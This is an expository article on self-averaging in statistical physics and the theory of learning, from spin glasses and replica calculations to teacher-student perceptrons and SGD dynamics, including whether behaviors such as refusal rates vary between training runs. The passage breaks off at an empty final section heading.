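# Self-averaging in the statistical mechanics of learning, and whether learned behavior self-averages

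## What self-averaging is, and what is random in a training run

In statistical physics, a quantity is self-averaging if it takes nearly the same value in almost every large random system of a given kind, so measuring it in one system gives a good estimate for the others. Ilya Lifshitz, one of the founders of the theory of disordered systems, introduced the concept. Training a neural network also involves chance, so we can ask which properties must agree between two models trained with the same recipe.

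A recipe here is everything the developer chooses (data source, architecture, optimizer, settings), and a run is one execution of it. Two runs of the same recipe will not produce models with identical weights, but the models may well make errors at the same rate on fresh data. It is less obvious whether they will refuse the same share of requests, or follow the same rule on an input unlike anything in the training data. A developer who tests one model and then retrains by the same recipe relies on some of these agreements, whether or not anyone has checked them.

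### One sample for all

Physicists face the problem with materials whose make-up is partly random. In a spin glass, a kind of disordered magnet, the couplings between atomic magnets vary at random in strength and sign. Physicists call this randomness quenched, meaning that it is set before the system starts to evolve and stays fixed while the magnets flip. One particular draw of the randomness is called a sample, or realization. In principle, every measurable property depends on the draw. Castellani and Cavagna, in *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians*, remark that this would be a disaster if it held in practice, because physicists want a theory of spin glasses in general and not of a single piece of material. Efrat and Schwartz, in *Self-averaging in random systems*, point out that the piece in the laboratory has exactly one realization of the disorder, so there is no physical need to average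 over realizations. Theorists take that average for mathematical convenience, and it describes the piece only if the quantity being averaged is self-averaging.

The definition needs a measure of spread. Let N be the size of the system (the number of atoms, say) and let X be some quantity with a definite value in each sample. Its relative variance is

R_X = (variance of X over samples) / (mean of X over samples)²

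and X is self-averaging when R_X goes to zero as N grows without bound, which physicists call the thermodynamic limit. The square root of R_X gives the usual fractional distance between one sample and the mean, so an R_X of 0.01 means that samples typically sit about 10% away from it. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in probability, turns this into a guarantee: the chance that a single sample misses the mean by more than a fraction d is at most R_X/d².

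The simplest case is a sum X of N independent random terms, each with nonzero mean m and variance s². Means add, and so do the variances of independent terms, so X has mean Nm and variance Ns². Then R_X = Ns²/(Nm)² = s²/(m²N), which falls as 1/N because the variance of the sum grows more slowly than the square of its mean.

Neighboring atoms act on one another, so a property of a material is not a sum of independent terms, but it can come close. Wiseman and Domany (1995), in *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems*, credit the argument for this to the physicist R. Brout. Suppose a sample is divided into n blocks, each much wider than the distance over which atoms influence one another (the correlation length). The blocks touch only at their faces. If we neglect that contact, a property such as the energy per atom is an average of n independent values, and its variance is proportional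 to 1/n. Wiseman and Domany simulated two-dimensional magnets with random couplings and found this behavior in every property they examined, as long as the magnet was far from its phase transition. At the transition, the correlation length reaches the size of the whole sample, so no independent blocks remain and the argument fails.

The argument also carries over poorly to neural networks, because it needs parts that barely interact, and in a fully connected layer every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. Where self-averaging holds in models of learning, it needs a different justification. It holds, for example, in the perceptron, a single-layer network for which nearly every large training set yields the same error.

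Self-averaging quantities can converge at different speeds. *Self-averaging in many-body quantum systems out of equilibrium* (2019) distinguishes strong self-averaging, where the relative variance R_X falls in inverse proportion to size, from weak self-averaging, where it falls as a smaller power of inverse size. It also reports cases where R_X shrinks or grows exponentially with size. The paper treats R_X as a function of time, so one can ask whether a quantity self-averages at any moment, not only after the system settles. This suits neural networks, which developers seldom train to anything like equilibrium.

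Self-averaging is a property of individual quantities, so in the same set of samples one quantity may be practically fixed while another varies widely. Efrat and Schwartz simulated a magnet of 32 × 32 × 32 sites in a random magnetic field. The mean of its free energy (defined below) was roughly 10,000 times the standard deviation at every temperature and field strength, so R_X was about one in a hundred million. For the susceptibility, which measures how strongly the magnet responds to an outside field, the ratio of mean to standard deviation stayed small throughout the magnet's ordered phase.

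Pastur and Slavin (2014), in *On the Area Law for Disordered Free Fermions*, list free energy, magnetization and conductivity among the properties that become nonrandom in large samples. They then give an exception, the entanglement entropy of a block in a one-dimensional chain, which measures how closely the block's quantum state is tied to that of its surroundings. They computed a lower and an upper bound on this entropy for each of 15,000 random chains of 30,000 sites, and the two sets of bounds covered practically the same range. If the entropy were the same for every chain, all the lower bounds would fall below it and all the upper bounds above it, so the two ranges could not overlap.

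### Coin flips, and why physicists average a logarithm

Bordelon, Shan and colleagues use coin flips in *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist* to show how easily self-averaging disappears. Flip N fair coins, score 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let X be the total. Each flip has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4, so the relative variance R_X is exactly 1/N. Now let Y = 2^X, so each head doubles Y. Because the flips are independent, the mean of Y is a product of N factors of (1 + 2)/2, or (3/2)^N. But a typical sequence has close to N/2 heads, so a typical Y is about 2^(N/2), or roughly 1.414^N. The ratio of the mean to the typical value therefore grows exponentially with N. The relative variance of Y is (10/9)^N − 1, which also grows without limit.

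| Flips | Relative variance of X | Relative variance of 2^X | Mean of 2^X divided by its typical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 38,000 | about 360 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 6 × 10^45 | about 4 × 10^25 |

At 100 flips, most of the mean of Y comes from sequences with around 67 heads, and fewer than one sequence in a thousand has that many. More than half of all sequences give a Y at least 360 times smaller than the mean. The base-2 logarithm of Y is just X, which does self-average. According to Bordelon and colleagues, a quantity that does not self-average often has a logarithm that does.

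*Scattering theory of transport through disordered magnets* (2019) reports calculations on two models of a disordered magnet in which the relative variance of the conductance rose with the length of the sample, while that of its logarithm fell. The paper also states that in a one-dimensional disordered conductor at finite temperature, even the logarithm self-averages only marginally, with a relative variance that decays logarithmically with length.

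The partition function Z, the central object of statistical mechanics, has the same structure as Y. It is a sum over every configuration the system could take, each weighted by exp(−E/T), where E is the configuration's energy and T the temperature. Energies add across the parts of a system, so their exponentials multiply, and Z grows or shrinks exponentially with N. The logarithm in the free energy, F = −T log Z, turns these products back into sums, so F is extensive, meaning that it grows in proportion to N. *Directed polymer in a random medium* gives the rule of thumb that extensive quantities generally self-average, while others may not. Castellani and Cavagna put the variance of the free energy per atom at order 1/N. Physicists therefore average log Z over samples, rather than Z.

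The quenched average is the average of log Z. The annealed average, which is much easier to compute, is the logarithm of the average of Z. It lets the couplings fluctuate along with the magnets. This may do no harm at high temperature but, as Castellani and Cavagna explain, it normally gives the wrong answer at low temperature, where the magnets freeze into a state that depends on the couplings. An expansion in Bhattacharjee's *Directed polymers and Randomness* shows that the two averages differ by about half the relative variance of Z when that variance is small.

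Physicists often assume self-averaging without proving it. *Applications of Large Random Matrices in Communications Engineering* (2013) contrasts this practice with random matrix theory, where mathematicians prove that certain random quantities converge to fixed values. The assumption is common in work with the replica method, a technique for computing the average of log Z that theorists have used widely on models of learning. Bordelon and colleagues list self-averaging among the conditions for using the method. In spin glasses, some quantities do not self-average, however large the sample.

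### The random ingredients of a run

Bordelon and colleagues adapt the magnet model to learning by replacing the energy with the training loss and the atomic magnets with the network's weights. The training data, which stay fixed while the weights change, correspond to the random couplings. The quantity of interest might be the generalization error, which is the expected error on new inputs from the training distribution. The theory averages over both data sets and all the weight settings that minimize the loss on a given data set. A developer does neither, because a run has one training set and ends at one setting of the weights. Even perfect agreement between data sets would therefore not show whether different minimizers for the same data behave alike.

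Which setting a run reaches depends on further draws. An ordinary training run has at least these random ingredients:

- The sampled data. The training set is one draw from a much larger pool of possible examples.
- The starting weights. Before training begins, the program fills the network with small random numbers.
- The data order. The optimizer works through the examples in small batches, and a random shuffle decides which examples come together and when.
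- Hardware noise. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, the order of addition can change from one execution to the next, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on that order.

The first two are quenched in the strict sense. Data order is too, if the program draws it in advance. Hardware noise enters at every step and is more like the thermal motion of atoms. A seed, the number that fixes a run's pseudo-random draws, determines the starting weights and data order but not the hardware noise, so two runs with the same seed can still diverge. Some training methods add more random draws, such as reinforcement learning in which a language model trains on responses it has sampled itself.

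The total variance of any quantity across training runs is the sum of two terms. The first is the variance between runs on the same data set, averaged over data sets. The second is the variance between data sets in their average result. Changing only the seed and retraining on one data set gives an estimate of the first term but not the second. Physics calculations that average over training sets often concentrate on the second, so a theorem about one term and an experiment on the other can reach different conclusions without either being wrong.

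Size also has to be defined carefully. A magnet has one obvious size, but a learning problem has several: the input dimension (how many numbers describe one input), the number of examples, the width of the network (units per layer) and its depth (number of layers). Replica calculations send the size of the system and the number of examples to infinity together, at a fixed ratio. Bordelon and colleagues acknowledge that no real problem reaches this limit, but maintain that the method models sufficiently large problems accurately. A relative variance can go to zero in one limit but not in another. For example, if a network grows ever wider but is always trained on a hundred examples, its error can still depend on which hundred the developer drew.

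### Dispositions, and two questions about spread

Physicists have studied generalization error more than any other quantity in models of learning, but people who deploy a model often care more about its dispositions. A disposition is the rate at which a trained model shows a given behavior over a stated distribution of inputs, such as the rate at which it refuses questions in a particular collection of medical queries, which might be 3%. Describing a model as cautious doesn't specify a disposition until someone states the inputs and what counts as caution. One quantity can self-average when another doesn't, so a training recipe could determine the generalization error almost exactly while a disposition still varies randomly from run to run.

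R_X can mislead when X is a rate. Suppose a recipe yields models that refuse 2% of requests on average, with a standard deviation of two percentage points between runs. The relative variance is then 1 for the refusal rate but about 0.0004 for the compliance rate, although the spread is identical. *Self-averaging in many-body quantum systems out of equilibrium. II* (2019) recommends using the plain variance when the mean is exactly zero. Rare behaviors need similar caution, so the variance should be reported alongside R_X. The shape of the distribution also matters. Castellani and Cavagna give the example of a bimodal quantity, one whose values fall into two separate clusters, which is not self-averaging and whose average is a very poor guide. If half the runs of a recipe refused nearly every request of some kind and the other half refused almost none, the mean refusal rate of 50% would describe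 none of the models.

Self-averaging depends on whether the spread between runs shrinks as size grows, not on how large the spread is at one size. One recipe might produce refusal rates with a standard deviation of one percentage point between runs, in small and large models alike, around a constant mean. Another might have a standard deviation of 20 points in small models, 10 in models four times larger, and 5 in models four times larger again. Only the second recipe gives a self-averaging refusal rate, if the trend continues, but a developer who has to rely on a single small model would be much better off with the first.

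Repeated runs at one size can measure the spread at that size, but showing how the spread changes with size takes repeated runs at several sizes. Wiseman and Domany point out that in simulations of magnets, larger systems need fewer samples for the same accuracy if the relative variance falls with size. If it doesn't fall, they need just as many samples, and each one takes more computation. For neural networks, that would mean training the largest model as many times as the smallest.

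## Why nearly every training set gives a perceptron the same error

A perceptron takes N numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. Its generalization error self-averages even though the perceptron, unlike a magnet, has no nearly independent blocks. For the simplest learning rule, a page of algebra shows why, and how much the error still varies from one training set to another.

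### Teacher and student

It is easier to measure how well a network has learned when the right answers are known. In the teacher-student model, a second perceptron, the teacher, supplies them. Cornacchia, Mignacco and colleagues (2022) trace this setting to the physicists Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida in *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron*. The teacher has a fixed weight vector T. We draw P random inputs, each made of N independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the teacher labels them. Training then adjusts the student's weight vector w using only the inputs and their labels. N and P grow together at a fixed ratio α = P/N, where α = 5 means five examples per weight.

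The student errs on a fresh input when its output differs from the teacher's. Each perceptron divides the space of inputs with a flat boundary at right angles to its weight vector. Let θ be the angle between T and w. In the plane that contains both vectors, the two boundaries are lines that cross at the angle θ, and student and teacher disagree only inside two opposite wedges between the lines. Random inputs fall in every direction of this plane with equal probability, so the chance of landing in a wedge is 2θ/2π, or θ/π. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, express this through the overlap R, the cosine of θ:

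generalization error = arccos(R)/π

An overlap R of 0 (unrelated to the relative variance R_X) gives an error of 1/2, which is no better than guessing, and an overlap of 1 gives no error. The student's N weights affect the error only through R, so R is an order parameter. If R is the same for nearly every training set, the error is too.

### The Hebb rule, worked through

The Hebb rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, multiplies each training input by its label and adds up the results:

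w = (1/N) × (sum over the P examples of label × input)

The rule uses no starting weights, and it sums over the examples, so their order doesn't matter. The training set is therefore the only source of randomness. Horner and Kühn (1996), in *Neural Networks*, find the error by splitting w into a part along the teacher's vector T, taken to have length 1, and a part perpendicular to it.

The contributions along the teacher T add up because they are all positive. The label is the sign of T·x, where x is the input, so the label times T·x is |T·x|. For large N, T·x follows a standard Gaussian distribution, so |T·x| has mean √(2/π) and variance 1 − 2/π. The sum of |T·x| over αN examples, divided by N, has mean α√(2/π) and variance α(1 − 2/π)/N.

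The examples' contributions perpendicular to the teacher mostly cancel. The label is independent of this part of the input, so the sum is a random walk of P steps in N − 1 dimensions. Each coordinate of the walk is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance α/N. The squared length is the sum of N − 1 squared coordinates, so its mean is close to α and its variance is close to 2α²/N. The direction of the walk is therefore completely random, but its length is almost fixed at √α because so many coordinates contribute to it.

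The tangent of θ is the perpendicular length divided by the length along the teacher, √α / (α√(2/π)) = √(π/(2α)). The error therefore tends to

(1/π) arctan √(π/(2α))

The variances also give the spread. The part along the teacher has relative variance (π/2 − 1)/(αN). The squared perpendicular length has relative variance 2/N, and taking the square root divides this by four for small fluctuations, which leaves 1/(2N). The two parts are independent, so the relative variance of their ratio, tan θ, is approximately the sum:

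[(π/2 − 1)/α + 1/2] / N

At α = 5, tan θ tends to 0.560 and the error to 0.163 as N grows. The standard deviation of tan θ is about 0.784/√N times its mean. Using the slope of the arctangent to convert this to the error gives a standard deviation of 0.106/√N.

| Examples per weight (α) | Limiting error | Standard deviation, N = 100 | Standard deviation, N = 10,000 | Relative variance of the error |
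|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.016 | 0.0016 | 0.32/N |
| 5 | 0.163 | 0.011 | 0.0011 | 0.43/N |
| 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 | 0.0006 | 0.48/N |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.50/N |

With 10,000 inputs and 50,000 examples, about two training sets in three give an error between 16.2% and 16.4%. The relative variance falls as 1/N, where N is the number of inputs, which is strong self-averaging. Adding examples at fixed N reduces the error and its standard deviation, but the relative variance rises slowly toward 1/(2N), so only increasing N reduces it.

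The choice of training set barely affects how many mistakes a student makes, but it strongly affects which inputs the student gets wrong. If two Hebb students learn from separate training sets, the perpendicular parts of their weights point in unrelated directions, and the overlap between the students is only R². At α = 5 that is 0.76, so they disagree on 22% of fresh inputs, although each is wrong on 16%.

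### Sampling from all the students that fit

A Hebb student usually mislabels some of its own training examples. Most training methods are designed to fit the examples, and many different weight vectors may do so equally well. Gardner studied all of them at once. Only the direction of the weight vector w matters, so we can fix its length, and the possible students then form the surface of a sphere in N dimensions. Each example rules out the students that mislabel it. The students that remain after P examples form the version space, and physicists call its size the Gardner volume, Z. Training then means picking a student uniformly at random from the version space, which is known as Gibbs learning. There are now two sources of randomness, the training set and the choice of student.

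A rough count shows why the pick hardly matters. For large N, students with overlap R occupy a share of the sphere that behaves like (1 − R²)^(N/2), so the great majority have an overlap near zero. But a student with overlap R labels a random example correctly with probability 1 − arccos(R)/π, so on average a fraction (1 − arccos(R)/π)^(αN) of such students survive all the examples. The surviving volume at overlap R is therefore about exp(N s(R)), where

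s(R) = ½ ln(1 − R²) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)

As R rises, the first term falls and the second grows, so s peaks in between. At N = 10,000, if s at some other overlap is 0.01 below its peak, the students there occupy a volume smaller than that at the peak by a factor of e^100. *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* applies this reasoning to the volume for a typical training set, and concludes that a student picked at random from it has the most probable error with probability approaching 1 as N grows. Worse students that fit every example also exist, but they occupy a vanishingly small share of the volume.

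The rough count has a flaw: it is an annealed calculation, which averages the volume itself over training sets. Each example multiplies Z by another random factor, so Z does not self-average, just like 2^X in the coin-flip example. At α = 5, the peak of s(R) corresponds to an error of 0.155, and at large α the error approaches 1/α. Both values are too high. A typical training set calls for the quenched average, that of ln Z. Lucibello and Malatesta compute it with the replica method in four steps:

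1. They replace the logarithm with powers, using the fact that the average of ln Z is the limit of (average of Z^n − 1)/n as n goes to zero. For a whole number n, Z^n is the joint volume of n students, called replicas, that all fit the same training set. Averaging over training sets is now manageable, but it links the replicas, because they share their data.
2. They introduce order parameters. After averaging, the individual weights matter only through the overlap of each replica with the teacher and the overlap of each pair of replicas.
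3. They write the average as an integral of exp(N S) over these overlaps. S weighs how many groups of students have the given overlaps against how likely such a group is to fit the examples. For large N, the maximum of S dominates the integral.
4. They guess that all replicas are alike, so that one number R describes every overlap with the teacher and one number q every overlap between replicas. This guess is called replica symmetry. They then let n go to zero, as if it had never been a whole number.

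According to lecture notes by Coolen, the mathematician Marc Kac was the first to use the replica trick, in 1968, and David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick brought it into physics in 1975. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) is an early application of the trick to a perceptron that learns from a reference perceptron.

The calculation also yields q = R. Lucibello and Malatesta explain this by symmetry. The teacher comes from the same distribution as the students, so nothing in the training data distinguishes it from another random pick from the version space. Two students that fit the same data therefore disagree with each other exactly as often as each disagrees with the teacher.

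This leaves one equation for R. Lucibello and Malatesta work with weights of ±1. For continuous weights, the equation follows from formulas in Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon (1997), in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*:

R/√(1 − R) = (α/π) × average over t of [exp(−Rt²/2) / H(√R t)]

Here t is a standard Gaussian variable, and H(x) is the probability that such a variable exceeds x. Solving the equation numerically at α = 5 gives R = 0.932 and an error of 0.118, compared with 0.163 for the Hebb rule.

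The gap between the two rules widens with more data. The Hebb error decays as 0.40/√α, while Buhot and colleagues give 0.625/α for a random pick from the version space. They also give 0.5005/α for the maximum-margin student, whose boundary stays as far as possible from every training example, and 0.442/α for the best possible predictor. Horner and Kühn give 0.57/α for the maximum-margin student. The error therefore depends heavily on the learning rule but very little on the particular training set.

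Buhot and colleagues also tested self-averaging by simulation. They trained perceptrons with a cost function designed to reach the lowest possible error, at seven values of α from 1 to 14 and at least seven sizes N for each, with 500 to 20,000 training sets per combination. At every α, the variance of the error was proportional to 1/N and extrapolated to zero. The mean error also shifted by an amount proportional to 1/N, so small perceptrons did slightly better on average than the theory for infinite N predicts. But the standard deviation falls only as 1/√N, and it was large enough for an individual perceptron to do worse than predicted. Buhot and colleagues attribute the shift to the finite number of possible inputs, since a small perceptron trains on a larger share of them. That share falls exponentially with N, which is much too fast to explain a shift proportional to 1/N.

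### From a plausible guess to a theorem

This argument is not a proof. The fourth replica step is a guess, and Haussler, Kearns and colleagues pointed out in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* that the method also exchanges the order of two limits without justification. Instead of using replicas, they took a finite set of possible students, grouped them by generalization error, and computed the expected number in each group that would fit m random examples. A student with error ε fits them all with probability (1 − ε)^m. If the expected number of students above some error level that fit the data is at most 0.01, then with probability at least 99%, every student that fits the data has an error no higher than that level. This guarantee includes the worst student in the version space, so it holds however the training method chooses among them. But it is only an upper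 bound, and doesn't show that the students' errors cluster around one value below it.

Sollich's *Learning in large linear perceptrons and why the thermodynamic limit is relevant* demonstrated self-averaging for a simpler network, the linear perceptron, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs instead of the sum's sign. Gradient descent trains it to minimize squared error plus a penalty of strength λ on large weights. Most of the perceptron's learning behavior follows from the response function G, which is the average of 1/(λ + a) over the eigenvalues a of the training inputs' correlation matrix.

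With no examples, all the eigenvalues are zero and G is exactly 1/λ. Sollich then adds examples one at a time. Each new example changes G by

(1/N) × (∂G/∂λ)/(1 + G)

plus an error term of order 1/N^(3/2). The first part depends only on G itself, so it adds no randomness of its own. The error terms from αN examples add up to at most order 1/√N, which vanishes as N grows, so every training set leads to the same G:

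G = [1 − α − λ + √((1 − α − λ)² + 4λ)] / (2λ)

Sollich showed that the random parts of the error terms largely cancel, so G fluctuates by an amount of order 1/N. The variance of G therefore falls as 1/N², faster than the variance of the Hebb error, which falls as 1/N.

Sollich also computed how far the average error at finite N is from its limit. The limit is accurate when N is much larger than a critical size, which is at most 1/(1 − α) for α below 1 and (3α + 1)/(α(α − 1)) for α above 1. The critical size is therefore less than 5 whenever α is below 0.8 or above 1.72, whatever the noise in the labels and the strength of the penalty. In those ranges, the limit is already accurate for a perceptron with a few tens or hundreds of inputs. Both bounds go to infinity as α approaches 1, where there are as many examples as weights, so a weakly penalized perceptron may have to be far larger there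 for the limit to be accurate.

Physicists relied on the replica formula for the ordinary perceptron for decades before *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) proved it. The theorem covers any model whose output is a possibly noisy function of a weighted sum of its inputs, subject to technical conditions. The students are sampled from the posterior distribution, the probability of each weight vector given the data. As the numbers of weights and examples grow in proportion, the logarithm of the partition function per weight converges in probability to the replica formula, meaning that the chance of a deviation larger than any fixed amount goes to zero. For almost every α, the overlap between the teacher and a sampled student also converges to a single value. The exceptions include points where the best possible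 error jumps, as it does near α = 1.249 for weights of ±1. The perceptron's error depends only on the overlap, so the error converges too.

These proofs assume the Bayes-optimal setting, in which the posterior uses the true distribution of teacher weights and the true labeling rule. According to *Overlap matrix concentration in optimal Bayesian inference* (2019), it is standard to show that a single-number overlap self-averages at all parameter values in this setting, whereas the overlap in spin glasses at low temperature does not. *Strong replica symmetry in high-dimensional optimal Bayesian inference* (2020) extends the result by showing that overlaps among any number of sampled students concentrate over both the sampling of students and the data. The variance between students trained on one data set and the variance between data sets therefore both vanish.

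Developers normally train by minimizing a loss instead of sampling from a posterior. Cornacchia and colleagues report that rigorous results also cover this case if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). They extended the theory from two classes to any fixed number k, where the order parameters become small matrices with k − 1 rows and columns. Their theorem requires a strongly convex penalty on the weights, which gives the training problem exactly one minimum. If training reaches that minimum, the learned weights depend only on the training set, not on the starting weights or data order. Neither group of proofs applies to a network with hidden layers, because its loss is usually non-convex with many minima and developers don't train it by exact posterior sampling.

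### What the result depends on

With Gaussian inputs, every direction in space is equivalent, so one teacher is as hard to learn as another. But it matters that the student can copy the teacher. Lucibello and Malatesta note that if the labels are random, the overlap is zero and the error stays at 1/2. The exact distribution of the inputs is not critical. Buhot and colleagues point out that the theory depends only on the mean and variance of the input components, and Sollich's method also handles inputs that vary more in some directions than in others.

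The ratio of examples to weights, α = P/N, is more important. If the number of weights N grows while the number of examples P stays at 500, α goes to zero and the Hebb student ends up guessing. Every training set then gives the same error, but only because no student has learned anything. If P grows while N stays at 100, the relative variance of the Hebb error levels off near 0.005 instead of going to zero.

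Gardner's calculation also assumes that training is equally likely to produce any student in the version space. Horner and Kühn note that gradient descent with suitable noise, run for long enough, would sample students according to their training error, as the theory requires. Ordinary training is much shorter, and a method that favored an unusual part of the version space could produce a different error.

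Finally, the quantity of interest must depend on a few order parameters that themselves self-average. According to Horner and Kühn, the generalization error is predictable because it depends on the distance between the student's and teacher's weights, which is an average over all the weights. Other quantities measured on the same students may not depend on such an average.

The Hebb students at α = 5 nearly all have an error of 16.3% on ordinary inputs, but they differ from one another on a cluster of inputs unlike the training data. Each input in the cluster is a fixed center plus the usual random numbers. The center is at right angles to the teacher's vector and has length √N, so it shifts a typical input component by about one standard deviation. The teacher labels half of the cluster +1. For a student, the center adds a constant to every weighted sum. The constant depends on the part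 of the student's weights perpendicular to the teacher's vector, and that part has a random direction. Across training sets, the constant has a standard deviation of √(1 − R²), or 0.49, times the spread of the sums within the cluster. About two-thirds of training sets produce a student that labels between 31% and 69% of the cluster +1. This share is a disposition, and it varies across training sets as much when N is a million as when N is a thousand.

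## Why the course of training can be predicted from a few numbers

The perceptron proofs do not cover networks with hidden layers. For these networks, physicists track how the weights change at each step of training. The calculation is simplest for online learning, in which each example is used for only one update. The examples are random, so the weights take a random path. But in a network with many inputs, a few summary numbers follow nearly the same path in every run.

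### The overlaps of a two-layer network

Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, give student and teacher one hidden layer each. The student has K hidden units. Unit i has a weight vector w_i with N entries, computes the field λ_i = w_i·x/√N from an input x, and applies an activation function g to it. The student's output is the sum of v_i g(λ_i) over its hidden units, where the v_i are output weights. The teacher has the same form, with M hidden units, weight vectors w*_n and fields ρ_n. The label is the teacher's output plus noise of standard deviation σ. The outputs are numbers instead of classes, so the generalization error is now half the mean squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's.

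An input affects the outputs only through the K + M fields. If N is large and the input consists of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the fields of a fresh input are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Their covariances then determine their whole distribution, and these covariances are the overlaps:

- Q_ik = w_i·w_k/N, between two hidden units of the student
- R_in = w_i·w*_n/N, between a student unit and a teacher unit
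- T_nm = w*_n·w*_m/N, between two teacher units

The error therefore depends only on Q, R, T and the output weights. For one hidden unit on each side, output weights of 1 and an S-shaped activation (the error function of x/√2), the formula is

error = (1/π) × [arcsin(Q/(1 + Q)) + arcsin(T/(1 + T)) − 2 arcsin(R/√((1 + Q)(1 + T)))]

If Q = T = 1, a student unrelated to the teacher (R = 0) has an error of 1/3, and a perfect copy (R = 1) has an error of zero. For larger networks, the error is a sum of such terms over all pairs of units. With four hidden units on each side and 784 inputs, the student has 3,136 first-layer weights, but only 10 distinct entries of Q and 16 of R change during training.

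### How small steps add up

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights after each example in the direction that reduces the error on it. Let e be the label minus the student's output, η the learning rate and g′ the slope of g. One step adds (η/√N) e v_i g′(λ_i) x to w_i. Taking the product with w*_n and dividing by N gives the change in R_in:

(η/N) × e v_i g′(λ_i) ρ_n

The factors after η/N form a random quantity whose mean and standard deviation do not shrink with N. A single step therefore shifts the overlap by an amount of order 1/N, and the random part of the shift is as large as the systematic part. Over αN steps, the systematic parts add up to order α. The random parts come from independent examples and largely cancel, so their sum is of order √(αN)/N = √(α/N). At N = 10,000 and α = 1, the random sum is about 1% of the systematic sum.

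The student's own overlaps change in the same way, but they also gain a term from the squared length of the step, (η²/N) e² v_i v_k g′(λ_i) g′(λ_k) × |x|²/N, where |x|²/N is close to 1 for large N. Even a step in a useless direction makes the weight vector longer, and later steps do not cancel this, so the term matters as much as the drift.

The averages of all these changes again depend only on Q, R, T and the output weights. Nothing else about the weights enters, which makes the equations closed. In the limit of large N they become ordinary differential equations, with α as time and angle brackets for the average over the fields and the label noise:

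dR_in/dα = η v_i ⟨e g′(λ_i) ρ_n⟩

dQ_ik/dα = η ⟨e [v_i g′(λ_i) λ_k + v_k g′(λ_k) λ_i]⟩ + η² v_i v_k ⟨e² g′(λ_i) g′(λ_k)⟩

If the output weights are also trained, they follow a similar equation. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla presented an analytic solution for general two-layer networks and used it to study the learning rate. In a companion paper, *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, they state that the technique becomes exact as the number of inputs N increases. Goldt and colleagues later proved this for smooth, bounded activation functions, showing that the expected distance between the actual overlaps and the solution of the equations is at most C/√N, where C depends on how long training lasts but not on N.

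### A student simple enough to solve by hand

The dependence on training time is easiest to follow in a linear student with one hidden unit, where g(x) = x and the output weight stays at 1. Let D = T − 2R + Q, the squared distance between the student's and teacher's weights divided by N. The error is D/2, and the two equations combine into one:

dD/dα = −η(2 − η) D + η²σ²

Without label noise, D decays as exp(−η(2 − η)α). In an individual run, each step multiplies D by approximately 1 − η(2 − η)z²/N, where z is a new standard Gaussian number. D is therefore a product of αN random factors, like 2^X in the coin-flip example, which did not self-average. Here, however, each factor differs from 1 by only about 1/N. The variance of ln D is 2αη²(2 − η)²/N, and the relative variance of D is about the same while it is small. For η = 1 and a fixed starting distance, this gives:

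| Steps per input (α) | Share of the initial error left | Standard deviation as a share of the mean, N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 4.5% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 7.8% | 2.4% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 14% | 4.5% | 0.45% |

The error self-averages at any fixed α, but longer training needs a larger N for the same agreement between runs. If the number of steps grew as N² instead of N, the relative variance would not shrink as N grew. But with label noise, D settles at ησ²/(2 − η), and for η = 1 its relative variance levels off at 2/N. For linear students with K hidden units, Goldt and colleagues give the same formula with ηK in place of η, and a single run with 784 inputs matched it.

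### Where the equations apply

Goldt and colleagues also compared the full equations with runs of students of several sizes with S-shaped activation functions, again using 784 inputs and one run per student. The runs stayed very close to the predicted curves, including a long plateau and the sharp drop in error after it. One run per curve cannot measure the spread between runs, but if large deviations were common, at least one would probably have appeared. Replacing the Gaussian inputs with MNIST images, a standard set of handwritten digits, did not change the relation between the student's size and its final error.

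Researchers now use the equations to design training schedules. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, treat the learning rate, the order of easy and hard examples, or the share of hidden units switched off at random as controls that can vary with α. They search for the schedule that gives the lowest final error. Because the order parameters follow a single path, the search involves a few equations instead of every weight in the network. Their framework also covers networks with a single layer of attention, the central component of the transformer networks behind language models. They report that agreement with simulations is "already excellent for moderate values of N".

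Other applications rest on weaker arguments. In *Dynamics of Meta-learning Representation in the Teacher-student Scenario* (2024), every step brings a new teacher as well as new examples. The paper gives a heuristic argument that the overlaps self-average if each step uses enough examples.

*Dynamics of Learning with Restricted Training Sets I. General Theory* (Coolen and Saad, 1999) lists four conditions that the standard method requires: a teacher that defines the task, a very large number of inputs, a finite number of hidden units, and far more examples than updates. Coolen and Saad regard the very large number of inputs as the least troublesome condition in practice.

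Reusing examples breaks the fourth condition. When an example returns, the weights already depend on it, so the student's fields on the training set are no longer Gaussian and covariances alone can't describe them. Coolen and Saad demonstrated this with perceptrons of 10,000 inputs trained on a fixed set of 5,000 examples. They then added the joint distribution of student and teacher fields to the order parameters and derived deterministic laws for the enlarged set. In this single-layer case, reuse requires a much longer description, but different training sets still lead to the same course of learning.

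The third condition is harder to meet in wide networks. Q has K² entries and the student's first layer has KN weights, so Q has more entries than the layer has weights once K exceeds N. In *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, Afanah and Rosenow (2025) replace the separate overlaps with three averages over all units, which gives them learning curves for both narrow and very wide students. Their calculation describes students in equilibrium at high temperature instead of following SGD step by step, so it does not show that the online equations hold in wide networks.

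### Nearly every run, or the average over runs

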